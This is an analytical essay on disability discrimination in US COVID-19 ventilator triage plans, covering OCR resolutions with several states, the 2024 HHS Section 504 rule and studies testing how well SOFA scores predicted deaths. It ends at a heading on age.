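Three aims can look alike in a triage plan. A hospital that wants to save the most lives considers who will survive the present illness, and it would choose Ben. One that wants to save the most life-years also considers how long each survivor will live, and it would usually choose Ann. One that judges quality of life considers how good those years will be, and it might turn away a patient because she uses a wheelchair, even if she is as likely to survive as anyone else and would live as long.

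Almost everyone in the dispute opposes judging patients' quality of life in triage. Persad defends counting life-years, but he agrees with the advocates that doctors' views of life with a disability are too biased to use. White's policy forbids quality-of-life judgments. The federal government took the same position in the early 1990s, when Oregon wanted to ration treatment under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, partly by each treatment's effect on quality of life. HHS concluded that the plan would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act.

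A quality-of-life judgment can still enter a plan through the word "healthy". Bagenstos quotes guidelines from the University of Washington Medical Center whose goal was "healthy, long-term survival". The hospital acknowledged that this meant giving less weight to the survival of older, "chronically debilitated" patients. A woman paralysed since childhood may have decades to live. A hospital that counted only years would have no reason to rank her lower, but one that counted healthy years might do so while its staff believed they were measuring survival.

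### Should life expectancy count?

Bagenstos has the same legal objection to giving disabled people lower priority as to excluding them. His exception for people who will die very soon anyway is too narrow to cover Ben, who may have several years left. He also objects that it unfairly places the burden of a shortage on people society already treats badly, who seldom help write the rules. He thinks even a lottery would be "fairer and more democratically legitimate".

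Persad replies with Bagenstos's own example of bus drivers. A state may consider epilepsy as well as blindness, even though epilepsy only makes an accident more likely and doesn't make safe driving impossible. Persad argues that a hospital should likewise be free to consider a disability that lowers a patient's chance of survival without making treatment futile.

He supports this with a calculation. Twenty patients have a 50% chance of surviving with treatment, another twenty have a 10% chance, and there are only twenty treatments. Treating the patients with better odds saves ten lives, while a lottery saves about six. Persad expects many of the extra survivors to be disabled, because disabled people are more likely to need intensive care and most disabilities do not reduce the benefit from it. This is plausible, but he has no count of actual patients. It would also be little comfort to someone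 whose own disability does lower her odds. Civil rights law protects individuals, and Persad accepts that a policy can be illegal even if it helps most disabled people.

The calculation is a good argument for ranking patients by their chance of leaving hospital alive, but it does not support the points that put Ann ahead of Ben, because using those points saves fewer lives. Persad therefore needs other arguments for counting life-years. One is that researchers can check a forecast of lifespan against how long similar patients lived, which they can't do with an opinion about quality of life. Another is that the law already relies on such forecasts, for example in calculating damages and deciding who can enter a hospice. He also cites a case in which poor long-term survival was accepted as a reason to refuse a liver transplant. Members of the public in community discussions of triage also supported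 counting life-years, though less strongly than counting the chance of survival.

The legal question remains open, and Persad admits there is little precedent on rationing scarce lifesaving treatment. He points out that OCR closed the Pennsylvania case while the state was still counting life-years. This suggests that OCR did not consider the practice plainly illegal, though it had made no finding either way. Once Pennsylvania dropped its list, a challenge to the remaining points would have had to rely more on Hellman and Nicholson's argument against neutral rules that disadvantage disabled people more than others. Federal regulations help such a challenge because they forbid criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the criteria are necessary for the service. The case might then depend on the purpose of emergency care. If the purpose is to get people through the present illness,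 a hospital doesn't need to know whether Ben will be alive in five years.

Critics also point out that life expectancy depends partly on what a society chooses to pay for. People with HIV or cystic fibrosis live much longer than they used to because activists won funding for research. Shorter lives can reflect poverty and racism, so counting expected years of life may penalise people twice for the same disadvantage.

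The forecasts may also be out of date. Many early state plans excluded people with cystic fibrosis whose lung function had fallen below a set level. This rule came from the Ontario protocol, which was meant to exclude people with more than a 50% chance of dying within one to two years. The rule was based on a 1992 study that used patient data from the 1970s and 1980s. By the time Ontario's planners adopted it, people with such poor lung function were already living longer than one to two years.

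Persad accepts part of this criticism. He prefers short-term forecasts, which are more certain and less affected by social injustice, and he treats saving life-years as less important than saving lives. Persad had cited the American Medical Association in support of considering how long a patient would benefit, but in December 2020 the association joined the National Academy of Medicine and other medical bodies in stating that hospitals should consider only the likelihood of death before or "imminently after" discharge.

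The Pittsburgh team also revised its rules, in April 2021. It dropped the points for expected death within five years, so a patient with three years to live would have the same priority as one with thirty. The team said that counting overall life expectancy was unfair to people with life-shortening disabilities and to those whose lives were shorter because of social inequality. It also replaced SOFA with a different predictor and subtracted a point for people from the most deprived neighbourhoods. Under these rules Ben would go ahead of Ann, unless the new predictor ranked their chances of survival very differently.

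The five-year points are therefore hard to defend. They could lead to more deaths, they relied on a forecast that doctors might have to make in 90 minutes, and the team that designed them dropped them within about a year. The case for considering death within one year is stronger, because it is easier to forecast and American rules for allocating donor lungs already take account of one-year survival. But even someone who agrees that one-year survival matters could think the 4 points the 2021 policy gives for it are too many. A patient with less than a 25% risk of dying in hospital and a year or less to live would get 5 points before any deductions, and would rank below someone with a risk above 75% and no points for long-term survival, who would get 4.

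### How other states changed their plans

Researchers sympathetic to the disability rights position collected 58 crisis plans from 35 states, covering the period up to January 2021. They checked whether each plan excluded people by diagnosis, considered long-term survival, or gave lower priority to people who would need more resources. They also checked whether each plan adjusted disabled patients' scores or protected ventilators that patients brought from home.

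Seventeen states had revised their plans during the pandemic, and twelve of them made their latest revision after May 2020. The other eighteen had not, and nine of those still had plans from before the pandemic. States with revised plans were significantly more likely to have no categorical exclusions and to let doctors adjust a disabled patient's score. Almost all of the 23 revisions moved towards what advocates wanted, but Vermont added exclusions, and New Mexico, Arizona and Alabama added long-term survival as a criterion.

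The researchers did not trace why each state acted. Advocates had written to officials in 38 states and filed more than a dozen legal complaints, so they probably had some influence, but states were also learning from one another and from the first wave of the pandemic.

Advocates had the least success in changing how plans treated long-term survival. Plans revised after May 2020 differed from the unrevised ones on every point the researchers checked except this one. This may be partly because the researchers counted any forecast beyond the first days or weeks after discharge as long-term, so a state that shortened its forecast from ten years to six months would have shown no change.

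## Tennessee and Utah: adjusting a score for disability

The disputes in Alabama and Pennsylvania were mostly about rules that planners used alongside SOFA, such as exclusion lists and points for chronic illness. A state could delete all these rules and still rank some disabled patients too low, because SOFA counts certain lifelong disabilities as new organ failure. OCR first addressed this problem in its resolution with Tennessee on 26 June 2020. Utah followed on 20 August, and Arizona in May 2021.

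### How a stable disability raises the score

SOFA takes its brain points from the Glasgow Coma Scale, a tool for measuring how severe a recent brain injury is. Staff rate how well a patient opens her eyes (1 to 4), speaks (1 to 5) and moves (1 to 6), then add up the ratings for a total from 3 (deepest coma) to 15 (fully alert). A patient who is wide awake but has never been able to speak gets 1 for speech, the same as an unconscious patient.

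These four invented patients are all awake and in their usual state of health:

| Patient | Eyes | Speech | Movement | Coma score | SOFA points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disability | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| Does not speak | 4 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Does not speak or move on command, but pulls away from pain | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Does not speak or move at all | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Suppose Carla, who has cerebral palsy and does not speak, comes to a New York hospital with pneumonia. Her lungs score 3 points, and her platelets, blood pressure and kidneys score 1 each. Those 6 points would make her red, New York's top priority, but 2 more points for her brain raise the total to 8 and make her yellow. Those 2 points are permanent. At the 120-hour reassessment, a patient needs a score of 7 or less to be red, so Carla's other organs must total 5 or less, while other patients' can total 7.

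Under the Pittsburgh model, the same 2 points would not have lowered her priority, because SOFA scores of 6 and 8 earn the same number of triage points. The harm depends on how close a patient's score is to a cut-off, so someone reading a plan can easily miss it.

HHS described the problem in the preamble to *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), a regulation under Section 504. It named autism and cerebral palsy as conditions that can affect speech or movement without raising the short-term risk of death, and wrote that SOFA may give such patients "an unduly pessimistic prediction of short-term survival". HHS relied on a statement from the American Academy of Developmental Medicine and Dentistry, a professional body, and cited no study comparing adjusted scores with unadjusted ones. The argument for adjusting the coma scale hardly needs such a study,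 because the points are supposed to record a failing brain and Carla's brain is working as it always has.

Evidence would be more useful for other organs. A woman's chronic kidney disease may make her more likely to die of pneumonia, so ignoring all her kidney points could make the prediction less accurate.

### What the states agreed to change

Disability law requires reasonable modifications, which are changes to a rule or procedure that give a disabled person a fair assessment. According to DREDF, a disability rights group that joined the complaint, Tennessee began requiring hospitals to modify SOFA so that it did not penalise people for conditions unrelated to their ability to benefit from treatment.

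Utah's Disability Law Center complained that the state's guidelines disqualified people with advanced neuromuscular disease, dementia, cystic fibrosis and other disabilities. It also objected to assessment tools that gave people lower priority for conditions unrelated to surviving COVID-19. According to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020), the state agreed that hospitals should modify its main scoring tool, a variant of SOFA called MSOFA, when necessary for "accurate use with patients with underlying disabilities".

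Bazelon Center's *Civil Rights Groups Secure Federal Approval of Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2021) describes a duty in Arizona to correct for the effect that "prior conditions may have" on organ failure scores. Unlike Tennessee's wording, Arizona's is not limited to conditions unrelated to the benefit of treatment, so it could cover the woman with kidney disease. A hospital would then have to work out how many of her points were misleading, and the announced terms include no formula for this.

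All three states also stopped considering long-term survival. DREDF called Tennessee the first to explicitly rule it out, ten weeks after Pennsylvania had kept it. Arizona had added long-term survival to its plan earlier in the pandemic and now prohibited considering it.

OCR closed the Utah complaint, like Pennsylvania's, without any finding of liability, so Alison Barkoff of the Center for Public Representation, another of the complainants, went too far when she said the Tennessee resolution made clear that such policies "constitute illegal disability discrimination". Still, the resolutions showed other states what OCR would ask for, and OCR continued to reach them under President Biden. Arizona's was the tenth, and the first of his presidency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Amends Virus Care Standards to Protect Disabled Patients* (2021).

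### Patients who need a ventilator for longer

Tennessee's new rules stopped hospitals from excluding patients because a disability might mean they need more time or resources to recover. Utah went further and dropped intensity and duration of treatment as criteria for everyone. Utah's rule is simpler to apply because a triage officer doesn't have to decide whether a disability is the reason a patient will recover slowly.

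This term can lead to more deaths. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator for the next 15 days and every patient who gets it has a 60% chance of survival. It could treat three patients who need five days each and expect 1.8 survivors, or one patient who needs all 15 days and expect 0.6. A planner who cares only about the number of survivors would choose the three.

But the planner would have to know on the first day how long each patient will need treatment. The advocates feared that doctors would guess from the diagnosis. A forecast based on the patient's own condition would be more defensible, and in a long shortage it might save many people. Utah's rule forbids even that kind of forecast, so it puts equal access ahead of some lives that good forecasts could save.

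A plan can also penalise slow recovery without mentioning it, as New York's does when reassessments move patients who aren't improving into a lower group. HHS noted in its 2024 preamble that people with some disabilities take longer to respond to a ventilator, so a hospital may need to give them a longer trial before judging whether the treatment is working.

### Personal ventilators and the New York lawsuit

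Some people use a ventilator every day at home and bring it with them to hospital. The Tennessee, Utah and Arizona terms protect only those personal machines from reallocation to other patients, so a patient who becomes ill enough to need a more powerful hospital ventilator presumably has to compete for it like everyone else.

Planners who allow reallocation can argue that a ventilator saves one life whoever uses it, and that the person most likely to survive should get it. But taking a home user's ventilator may kill her, even though her breathing was stable before she came to the hospital.

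New York's guidelines ranked people who used ventilators at home with all other patients. A passage quoted in Not Dead Yet's *Coleman quoted in Gothamist* warned that these users "may fail to meet criteria for continued ventilator use". Not Dead Yet, a disability rights organisation, sued the state in October 2020 with two other groups and four individuals. NCLEJ's *Lawsuit Challenges the New York State Department of Health’s Ventilator Allocation Guidelines*, a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers, called the case the first of its kind. The plaintiffs alleged that some ventilator users had already avoided hospital "for fear of being forcibly extubated", or having their breathing tubes removed against their will.

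The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York dismissed the case in *Not Dead Yet v. Cuomo* (2021), and a federal appeals court affirmed the dismissal in *Not Dead Yet v. Hochul*. The appeals judges found that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged an "imminent injury", as the legal publisher Mealey's reported in *2nd Circuit Upholds Dismissal Of Class Suit Over N.Y. Ventilator Use Guidelines* (2022). A federal court can't rule on a harm that is merely possible, so the judges did not settle whether taking a disabled person's ventilator is discrimination.

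If ventilator users sue before a shortage, a judge may find the danger too remote, but if they wait until a hospital is about to take the machine, they may have only hours. The first appeal ruling came more than two years after they filed their suit. OCR did not have to wait for a patient to lose a ventilator before persuading officials in Tennessee and Utah to rewrite their plans.

### Pressure to refuse treatment

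A do-not-resuscitate order directs staff not to try to restart a patient's heart. Under Utah's revised guidelines, hospitals may not impose such orders on whole groups of patients to save resources. They also may not pressure anyone into a particular decision about future care or make further treatment depend on that decision. They must explain all the options, including continued life support. According to The Arc's *Resolution of Federal Complaint Amidst Nationwide COVID-19 Surge Raises Bar*, OCR had not addressed this issue before. Arizona later adopted similar protections.

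Without these rules, a hospital could adjust Carla's SOFA points correctly and still free a ventilator by persuading her family that she would be better off without one. Her file would record a refusal of treatment, so an auditor who looked only at triage decisions would find nothing wrong.

### The 2024 federal rule

The state resolutions bound only the states that made them. The HHS regulation in force since 8 July 2024 applies nationwide to anyone who receives the department's funding. A separate rule under Section 1557 covers decision-support tools, including AI.

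Section 84.56 prohibits disability discrimination in medical treatment, including in its "allocation or withdrawal". Like OCR's March 2020 bulletin, it rules out decisions based on stereotypes or on a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. It also bars hospitals from denying a disabled patient care because they think she will be a burden on others. If she seeks treatment for a separate condition, such as pneumonia, the hospital must offer her what it would offer a similar patient without her disability. The hospital also may not use discriminatory methods to get her consent to withholding care.

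Doctors can still refuse a treatment they would refuse to any patient, or one that good medical evidence shows is inappropriate for the individual. HHS gives the example of a man with Alzheimer's who needs a ventilator for pneumonia. His doctor would break the rule by refusing it because life with Alzheimer's seems pointless, but could refuse it after reasonably concluding from medical evidence that it is clinically inappropriate for him.

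Section 84.57 bars a hospital or other recipient from deciding who gets a service, or on what terms, by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. A hospital can't, for example, count an extra year of life as worth less for someone with cystic fibrosis than for someone without it. The HHS fact sheet adds that the rule doesn't ban any particular method, only its discriminatory use. A triage plan that counted everyone's years equally might satisfy this section and still break other parts of the rule.

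Under section 84.68(b)(7), hospitals must make reasonable modifications when necessary to avoid discrimination, unless they can demonstrate that a modification would "fundamentally alter" the programme.

HHS confirmed in the preamble that disability law applies both when states write crisis standards and when hospitals use them. A plan may exclude everyone with a particular disability only if treatment would be futile for all of them, which rules out excluding people with Down syndrome from ventilators. A hospital may give someone lower priority because of an underlying disability only if the disability would stop the treatment from working or the patient from surviving until discharge "or shortly thereafter". HHS also wrote that hospitals may not rank disabled patients lower for their long-term life expectancy, which would probably rule out the points Pennsylvania kept in 2020. It was more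 cautious about the duration and intensity of treatment, writing only that using them "can constitute a violation".

Much of this detail is in the preamble, and the binding text mentions neither SOFA nor crisis standards. In April 2025, HHS declared that a different passage of the same preamble, on gender dysphoria, "does not have the force or effect of law", as DREDF recounts. A hospital could argue the same in court about the passage on the coma scale. Carla's lawyers would then have to rely on the general duties to treat her equally and make reasonable modifications. They would still have a good case, but they would have to convince a judge that those duties require a change to SOFA.

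HHS also did not guarantee patients a way to object. Commenters had suggested second opinions, appeals against treatment denials, and independent review boards that included disabled people. HHS called these "potentially promising practices" but did not require them. Carla can file a complaint with OCR, but the rule doesn't give her a hearing before the ventilator goes to someone else.

### What survived *Texas v. Kennedy*

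Seventeen states challenged the rule in September 2024 and argued that Section 504 itself was unconstitutional, a claim they later dropped. Nine states filed an amended complaint in January 2026 that was "focused entirely on the integration mandate", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Texas v. Becerra*. This mandate requires public programmes to serve disabled people in the community, where appropriate, rather than in institutions. The states still asked the court to strike down the whole rule.

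HHS defended the rule until June 2026, when the Justice Department issued an opinion that federal disability law contains no such mandate. The department then settled with the five states still in the case. The State of Texas and HHS's *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) lists the provisions they wanted removed: the definition of "most integrated setting", all of section 84.76 on integration, and four related passages. The list doesn't include sections 84.56 and 84.57. It also doesn't include the duty to make reasonable modifications, though one of the four passages, 84.68(d), is in the same section as that duty.

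The judge granted the motion on 23 September 2026. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026), a summary from an association of providers of care for older people, lists the same provisions as struck down. The treatment rules therefore remain in force nationwide, but the states can challenge them again because the judge dismissed their remaining claims without prejudice.

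It is harder to say whether the government will enforce the rules. HHS updated parts of its online fact sheet in 2026, and the page still explains sections 84.56 and 84.57 and their use in crisis standards. But HHS has also just asked a court to strike down part of its own regulation. Bruce Darling of the Center for Disability Rights told NPR, in *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026), that disabled people still have a right to integration on paper, but "whether it gets practically enforced is a serious question". He was not talking about triage, and the retreat on integration does not prove that OCR would ignore a discriminatory ventilator plan. But the fast resolutions of 2020 depended on officials who wanted to act. If OCR were less willing now, disabled patients would have to rely more on private lawsuits, which can fail, as the New York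 case shows.

### Does adjustment make the score too slow?

A triage officer could fairly object that SOFA is useful because it is quick and works the same way for everyone, while asking what each patient was like before she fell ill takes time and requires judgment. Carla may arrive alone and be unable to explain that she has never spoken. A visitor ban may keep out the one person who could explain it, which is a good reason for Tennessee's requirement that hospitals modify such bans when necessary. Removing too many points from Carla's score would also be a mistake, because it could give her a ventilator that would have been more likely to save someone else.

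But the same arithmetic doesn't measure everyone equally well. Of Carla's 8 points, 2 are unrelated to her pneumonia. Hospitals need a convention for scoring speech anyway, because a patient with a breathing tube can't talk at her 48-hour reassessment, whether or not she has a disability.

The adjustment could also be a fixed rule, such as subtracting the brain points a patient has when well. Carla's 2 points would become 0, and staff would need only one fact from her family or records. The rule works badly for Dan, who can't speak or move and has 3 brain points on an ordinary day. If he fell into the deepest coma, he would have 4 points, and the rule would reduce them to 1. A patient in the same coma who has no brain points when well would keep all 4.

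Another option is to give full marks for any response a disability prevents. Carla would get 5 for speech, which makes her coma score 15 and her brain points 0. If she later stopped both opening her eyes and moving, her coma score would be 7 and she would get 3 points, close to the 4 that anyone else in that state would get. The method would again work poorly for Dan. With full marks for speech and movement, his coma score could never fall below 12, so he could never get more than 2 points. Staff would need help from someone who knows how he shows that he is awake.

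So a simple rule is enough for Carla, and only patients like Dan need the slower individual assessment. A phone call to a carer should usually fit within the 90 minutes that the Pittsburgh model allows for a first assessment. A hospital would struggle to prove that such a call fundamentally alters a programme meant to find out who will survive. The objection is stronger against giving a disabled patient extra days on a ventilator, because someone else may die waiting for it. HHS accepts that a longer trial could sometimes be a fundamental alteration.

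Uniformity is harder to achieve, because the state's announced terms don't specify how to calculate a modified score. Two hospitals in Utah could both decide that Carla needed a modification and still give her different scores. State officials could fix this by publishing a method in advance and requiring hospitals to record the original score, the adjusted score and the reason for the change. Carla's family could then check whether staff had followed the method, and researchers could test whether the adjusted scores predicted deaths better than the original ones.

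## The SOFA score tested against actual deaths

Correcting SOFA for a patient like Carla helps only if the corrected score predicts who will die. The early state guidelines reported no validation, but researchers have since compared SOFA scores with the outcomes of tens of thousands of patients, with and without COVID-19. The score predicted death least accurately in patients about to need a ventilator, who are the people a triage officer would have to rank.

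### Patients about to go on a ventilator

ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation* describes an early test of the score that Robert Raschke and colleagues in Arizona published in February 2021. The study included 2,546 adults treated for COVID-19 pneumonia in 18 intensive care units between March and August 2020. Of these, 972 went on a ventilator at least four hours after starting oxygen, but 297 lacked the data for a SOFA score. For the other 675, the researchers calculated the score from the worst results in the 48 hours before intubation (the insertion of a breathing tube), because that is when triage would happen. About 60% of these patients died or went to a hospice.

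SOFA's ranking accuracy was 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Age alone reached 0.66, according to Healio's *SOFA score ‘inadequate’ for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021).

The team got 0.59 again with a later group of patients in Raschke, Rangan and colleagues (2022), *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)*. Both studies used 18 intensive care units in the Southwest over overlapping periods and probably shared some patients, so the second result is weaker confirmation than it looks. The second study also found that SOFA was very badly calibrated. Based on death rates from earlier research, the patients' SOFA scores implied a median risk of death of 18%, but 65% of them died.

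The team built a model for these patients using 11 facts, such as age, oxygen level and days on steroids, and it reached 0.75. Testing it in the hospitals that supplied its training data gave it an advantage, and no state could have used it in spring 2020. Still, the result shows that hospital records contained useful information that SOFA missed.

The largest test covered just over 15,000 ventilated COVID-19 patients in 86 American health systems. SOFA's accuracy was 0.66, compared with 0.71 for age alone and 0.74 for the two together. *Development and Internal Validation of a New Prognostic Model* notes that the researchers advised caution about using SOFA to ration ventilators. They also found that 31 of the 36 state plans with a method for ranking patients included SOFA.

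Adding chronic illnesses to age and SOFA barely improved the predictions. *Performance of crisis standards of care guidelines* (Jezmir, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) tested three versions of the state rules on 2,272 ventilated patients. One version used SOFA bands, another added points for chronic illness, and the third used the raw score. Here too, the points for chronic illness improved performance only modestly. Pennsylvania had used such points mainly to save life-years, so this doesn't show that they failed at their purpose. But a hospital would struggle to defend them as a much better way of predicting who will survive the present illness.

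### What 0.59 means for two patients

Suppose 200 patients like Raschke's arrive in random pairs, with one ventilator for each pair, and whoever doesn't get it dies. If 60% of patients die even on a ventilator, both patients in about 36 of the 100 pairs would die no matter who got it. In another 16 pairs, either patient would survive if treated. The choice of patient affects the number of survivors only in the remaining 48 pairs, where one patient would survive with treatment and the other would die even with it.

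| How the hospital chooses | Right choices in the 48 pairs | Total survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 24 | 40 |
| SOFA (0.59) | 28 | 44 |
| Age (0.66) | 32 | 48 |
| Perfect forecast | 48 | 64 |

So allocating ventilators by SOFA score saves about four more people per 100 ventilators than allocating them by coin toss. That gain is worthwhile, but in the pairs where the choice matters, the hospital would still give the ventilator to the wrong patient about 41% of the time.

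### Why other studies found higher accuracy

Some hospitals reported much better results. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction*, a study of 320 COVID-19 patients at Henry Ford Hospital, reports an accuracy of 0.883. Everyone with a score under 2 survived, and everyone with a score above 11 died. All the patients were in severe respiratory distress, but only 111 were intubated.

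This matters because a score looks more accurate when the group includes mildly ill people. Many of the survivors then have very low scores, and almost any measure of illness will rank them below the patients who died. Most of these easy comparisons disappear if everyone in the group needs a ventilator. *Predictive Value of SOFA and qSOFA for In-Hospital Mortality in COVID-19 Patients*, a small Romanian study, found an accuracy of 0.80 among 133 people admitted to hospital, of whom only 13.5% died.

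Gershengorn, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Value of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score*, examined 20,045 admissions to a single hospital system in Miami. The highest score from the first 48 hours in hospital predicted death with an accuracy of 0.835 for patients with COVID-19 and 0.810 for the rest. Among patients who went on a ventilator, the score taken just beforehand was less accurate, at 0.713 with COVID-19 and 0.792 without.

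The larger fall among COVID-19 patients fits a second explanation, which Raschke's team favoured. SOFA adds up damage to six organ systems, but many people with COVID-19 were dying of lung failure alone. In the first Arizona study, most patients had 3 or 4 points for their lungs, and large majorities had 0 or 1 for each other organ. The lungs can add at most 4 points, so patients with very different chances of survival could end up with nearly the same total. The Miami figures support this explanation only weakly, because the study had just 629 ventilated patients and the gap between those with and without COVID-19 could be due to chance.

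Sherak and colleagues, at Yale, doubted that a narrow range of scores was the problem, because scores varied as much among their 2,648 COVID-19 patients as among 75,601 intensive care patients from before the pandemic. But three-quarters of their COVID-19 patients never entered intensive care, so the comparison doesn't show how much scores vary among people who all need ventilators. When they looked only at COVID-19 patients in intensive care, SOFA's accuracy fell from 0.679 to 0.562.

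The SOFA score's accuracy also depends on when it is measured. In *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients as predictor of 28‐day mortality*, the first score had an accuracy of 0.57, while the average over the whole stay in intensive care reached 0.77. A triage officer can't use that average because she doesn't yet have the later scores. Gershengorn's team made a similar point about a Colorado study that reported 0.90 using each patient's highest score at any time in hospital, which may have come just before death.

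Sorted roughly by how ill the patients were, the COVID-19 results look less contradictory:

| Patients with COVID-19 | SOFA | Age |
|---|---|---|
| All admissions, Miami | 0.835 | – |
| All admissions, Romania | 0.80 | – |
| All admissions, Yale | 0.679 | 0.795 |
| Severe respiratory distress, Henry Ford | 0.883 | – |
| Intensive care, Yale | 0.562 | 0.698 |
| Before ventilation, Miami | 0.713 | – |
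| Before ventilation, 86 health systems | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Before ventilation, Arizona | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Henry Ford is still an outlier, and its patients were sicker than the average admission. The figures from patients about to be ventilated, which are the best guide to how SOFA would work in triage, range from poor to barely acceptable.

### How deadly is a score of 12?

A plan with a fixed cut-off has problems besides ranking accuracy. Alabama and New York both set their cut-offs at a SOFA score of 12. The 95% death rate that MDCalc reproduces for first scores of 12 to 14 seems to justify this, as do Henry Ford's results.

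Other hospitals had very different results. In Miami, about two-thirds of patients who reached a score of 12 or more in their first 48 hours survived, while 33.8% died in hospital or went to a hospice. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* reports a 48% survival rate for ventilated patients in the highest SOFA band in Rochester, New York. During New York City's first wave, only 11 of 49 patients with such scores survived.

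The patients differed in illness and treatment, and the Miami group included many people who never needed a ventilator. But planners can't take a cut-off from one hospital and assume that nearly everyone above it would die at another. Applying Alabama's cut-off in Rochester would have denied ventilators to a group of patients about half of whom survived with one.

### What priority bands lose

Most plans sorted patients into bands of SOFA scores instead of using the exact score, which made an already weak predictor less accurate. In the study of 86 health systems, banding cut accuracy from 0.66 to 0.54. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, tested New York's bands on patients receiving several kinds of life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals. They fitted their models in the Chicago area and checked them in the St Louis area, where SOFA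 had an accuracy of 0.54 and the bands 0.51.

The bands lose so much because most patients fall into the same one. In Rochester, 86% of patients had scores of 1 to 7, which New York colours red. If two Rochester patients needed the last ventilator, they would be in the same band about three-quarters of the time, and New York would choose between them by lottery, regardless of any difference in their scores.

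New York's planners wanted it that way, and they had a point, since a score this inaccurate gives little reason to prefer a patient with 5 points to one with 6. But the same inaccuracy makes it hard to justify treating a patient with 7 points so differently from one with 8. That one-point difference kept the invented pneumonia patient out of the lottery for red patients.

### Risk of death is not benefit from treatment

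None of these tests shows how much a ventilator improves a patient's chance of survival, which a triage officer who wants to save the most lives needs to know. A larger sample would not fix this, because the patients in the ventilator studies had received ventilators. Researchers could see who died with treatment but not who would have died without it.

Suppose Erin has an 80% chance of surviving on a ventilator and a 50% chance of surviving with only an oxygen mask. Frank has a 60% chance with a ventilator and a 5% chance with only a mask. A perfectly accurate score for death on a ventilator would put Erin first. But the hospital can expect 0.85 survivors if Erin gets the ventilator (0.80 plus 0.05) and 1.10 if Frank does (0.60 plus 0.50), because it improves his chances more than hers.

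The two measures are the same for someone who will certainly die within minutes without a ventilator. Many of the simulations assume that every patient is in this position, but that is less obviously true of patients like the one with pneumonia, who is tiring on a mask but still breathing.

Decisions to stop treatment also affect the death figures. Families and doctors often agree to stop when recovery looks unlikely. If they are more willing to stop when several organs are failing, more patients with high SOFA scores will die, and the score will look more accurate than it is. Age could also look like a better predictor than it is if doctors stop treating older patients sooner. The Rochester researchers had no data on decisions to withdraw treatment or on do-not-resuscitate orders, so they could not separate these deaths from the rest.

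Hospitals can't ethically run a trial in which they refuse ventilators to some patients to see what happens. Researchers have used simulations instead.

### Simulated shortages

The Rochester team took the records of 3,707 admissions in which an adult received a ventilator between April 2020 and May 2021. Their computer drew patients in pairs, gave some pairs one ventilator to share, and chose between the two patients according to each state's rules. A patient who got the ventilator lived or died as in real life, and the other was assumed to die. These are the gains over a lottery when there is one ventilator for every two patients:

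| Rule | Lives saved per 1,000 patients | Life-years saved per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Age, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 3,419 |
| Colorado 2020 (SOFA bands, chronic illness and age) | 26.3 | 2,681 |
| Exact SOFA score | 16.6 | 842 |
| New York 2015 (SOFA bands) | 13.1 | 409 |
| Maryland 2021 (SOFA bands and points for likely death within a year) | 8.5 | 423 |

New York's rule raised overall survival from 36.3% to 37.6%. All the gains were smaller when the shortage was milder. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, even the age rule saved only about 5 more people per 1,000 than a lottery.

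Maryland's result is relevant to the dispute over long-term survival because its extra points for people likely to die within a year should have helped it save life-years. It saved about as many life-years as New York, and fewer lives. The extra points may not fully explain this, since Maryland also used different SOFA bands and the researchers had to use an index of chronic illnesses to estimate who would die within a year. Saving lives and saving life-years can conflict, as in Ann and Ben's case, but in these records the rules that saved more lives generally saved more life-years as well, mainly because younger patients were more likely to survive and had longer to live.

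*Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) simulates New York's reassessments, which the Rochester team left out. It uses one hospital system's records from the spring 2020 surge and assumes rationing would begin when 95% of the system's pre-pandemic ventilators were in use. The simulated crisis lasted 15 days and involved 674 patients.

On average, the rule denied a ventilator to about 164 patients, 94% of whom had one and lost it at a reassessment. In reality, these patients had kept their ventilators, and 44.4% survived. Of the new patients who received the reallocated machines under the rule, 34.8% survived. The rule would have led to the deaths of about 73 people who would otherwise have survived, and saved about 53. The difference in survival rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = .06), and the data came from one hospital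 system at one time, but the estimate was a net increase of about 20 deaths.

In the simulation, almost half of the patients chosen to lose a ventilator under New York's rule had been on the ventilator for at least a week and had either a SOFA score of 8 to 11 or a lower one that was not improving. Of these patients, 60.6% survived. This suggests that the rule went wrong by treating slow recovery as failure, since people with severe COVID-19 often needed a long time on a ventilator. The finding supports the disability advocates who wanted longer trials for patients who recover slowly, although the problem also affected many patients without disabilities.

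Missing test results also distorted the ranking. Walsh and colleagues counted a missing organ score as normal, as other researchers do, and they expect hospitals would do the same in practice. Almost a third of the patients who were red when they first needed a ventilator lacked at least three of the six organ scores, and only 20% of them survived. A hospital using this rule would have given these patients top priority because it hadn't run the tests.

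The team then changed the rule so that officers would separate patients in the lowest group by their current SOFA score. Under this version, more people lost out, about 188, but only 25.3% of them would have survived. So a better allocation rule can save lives with the same predictor. However, the researchers designed and tested the change on the same surge, so it might do less well in another.

Neither simulation compares SOFA directly with first come, first served. New York City's figures suggest that leaving ventilators with the patients who already had them might have saved more people than reassessing those patients under the state's rule. But ventilators would have become free at different times, so the figures can't show which approach would have saved more. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that could test this. It runs eight strategies,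 including first come, first served and a lottery, on the records of 2,365 patients, and also tests what happens if some of the people refused a ventilator survive. The team is publishing the survival results separately.

### Why not use age?

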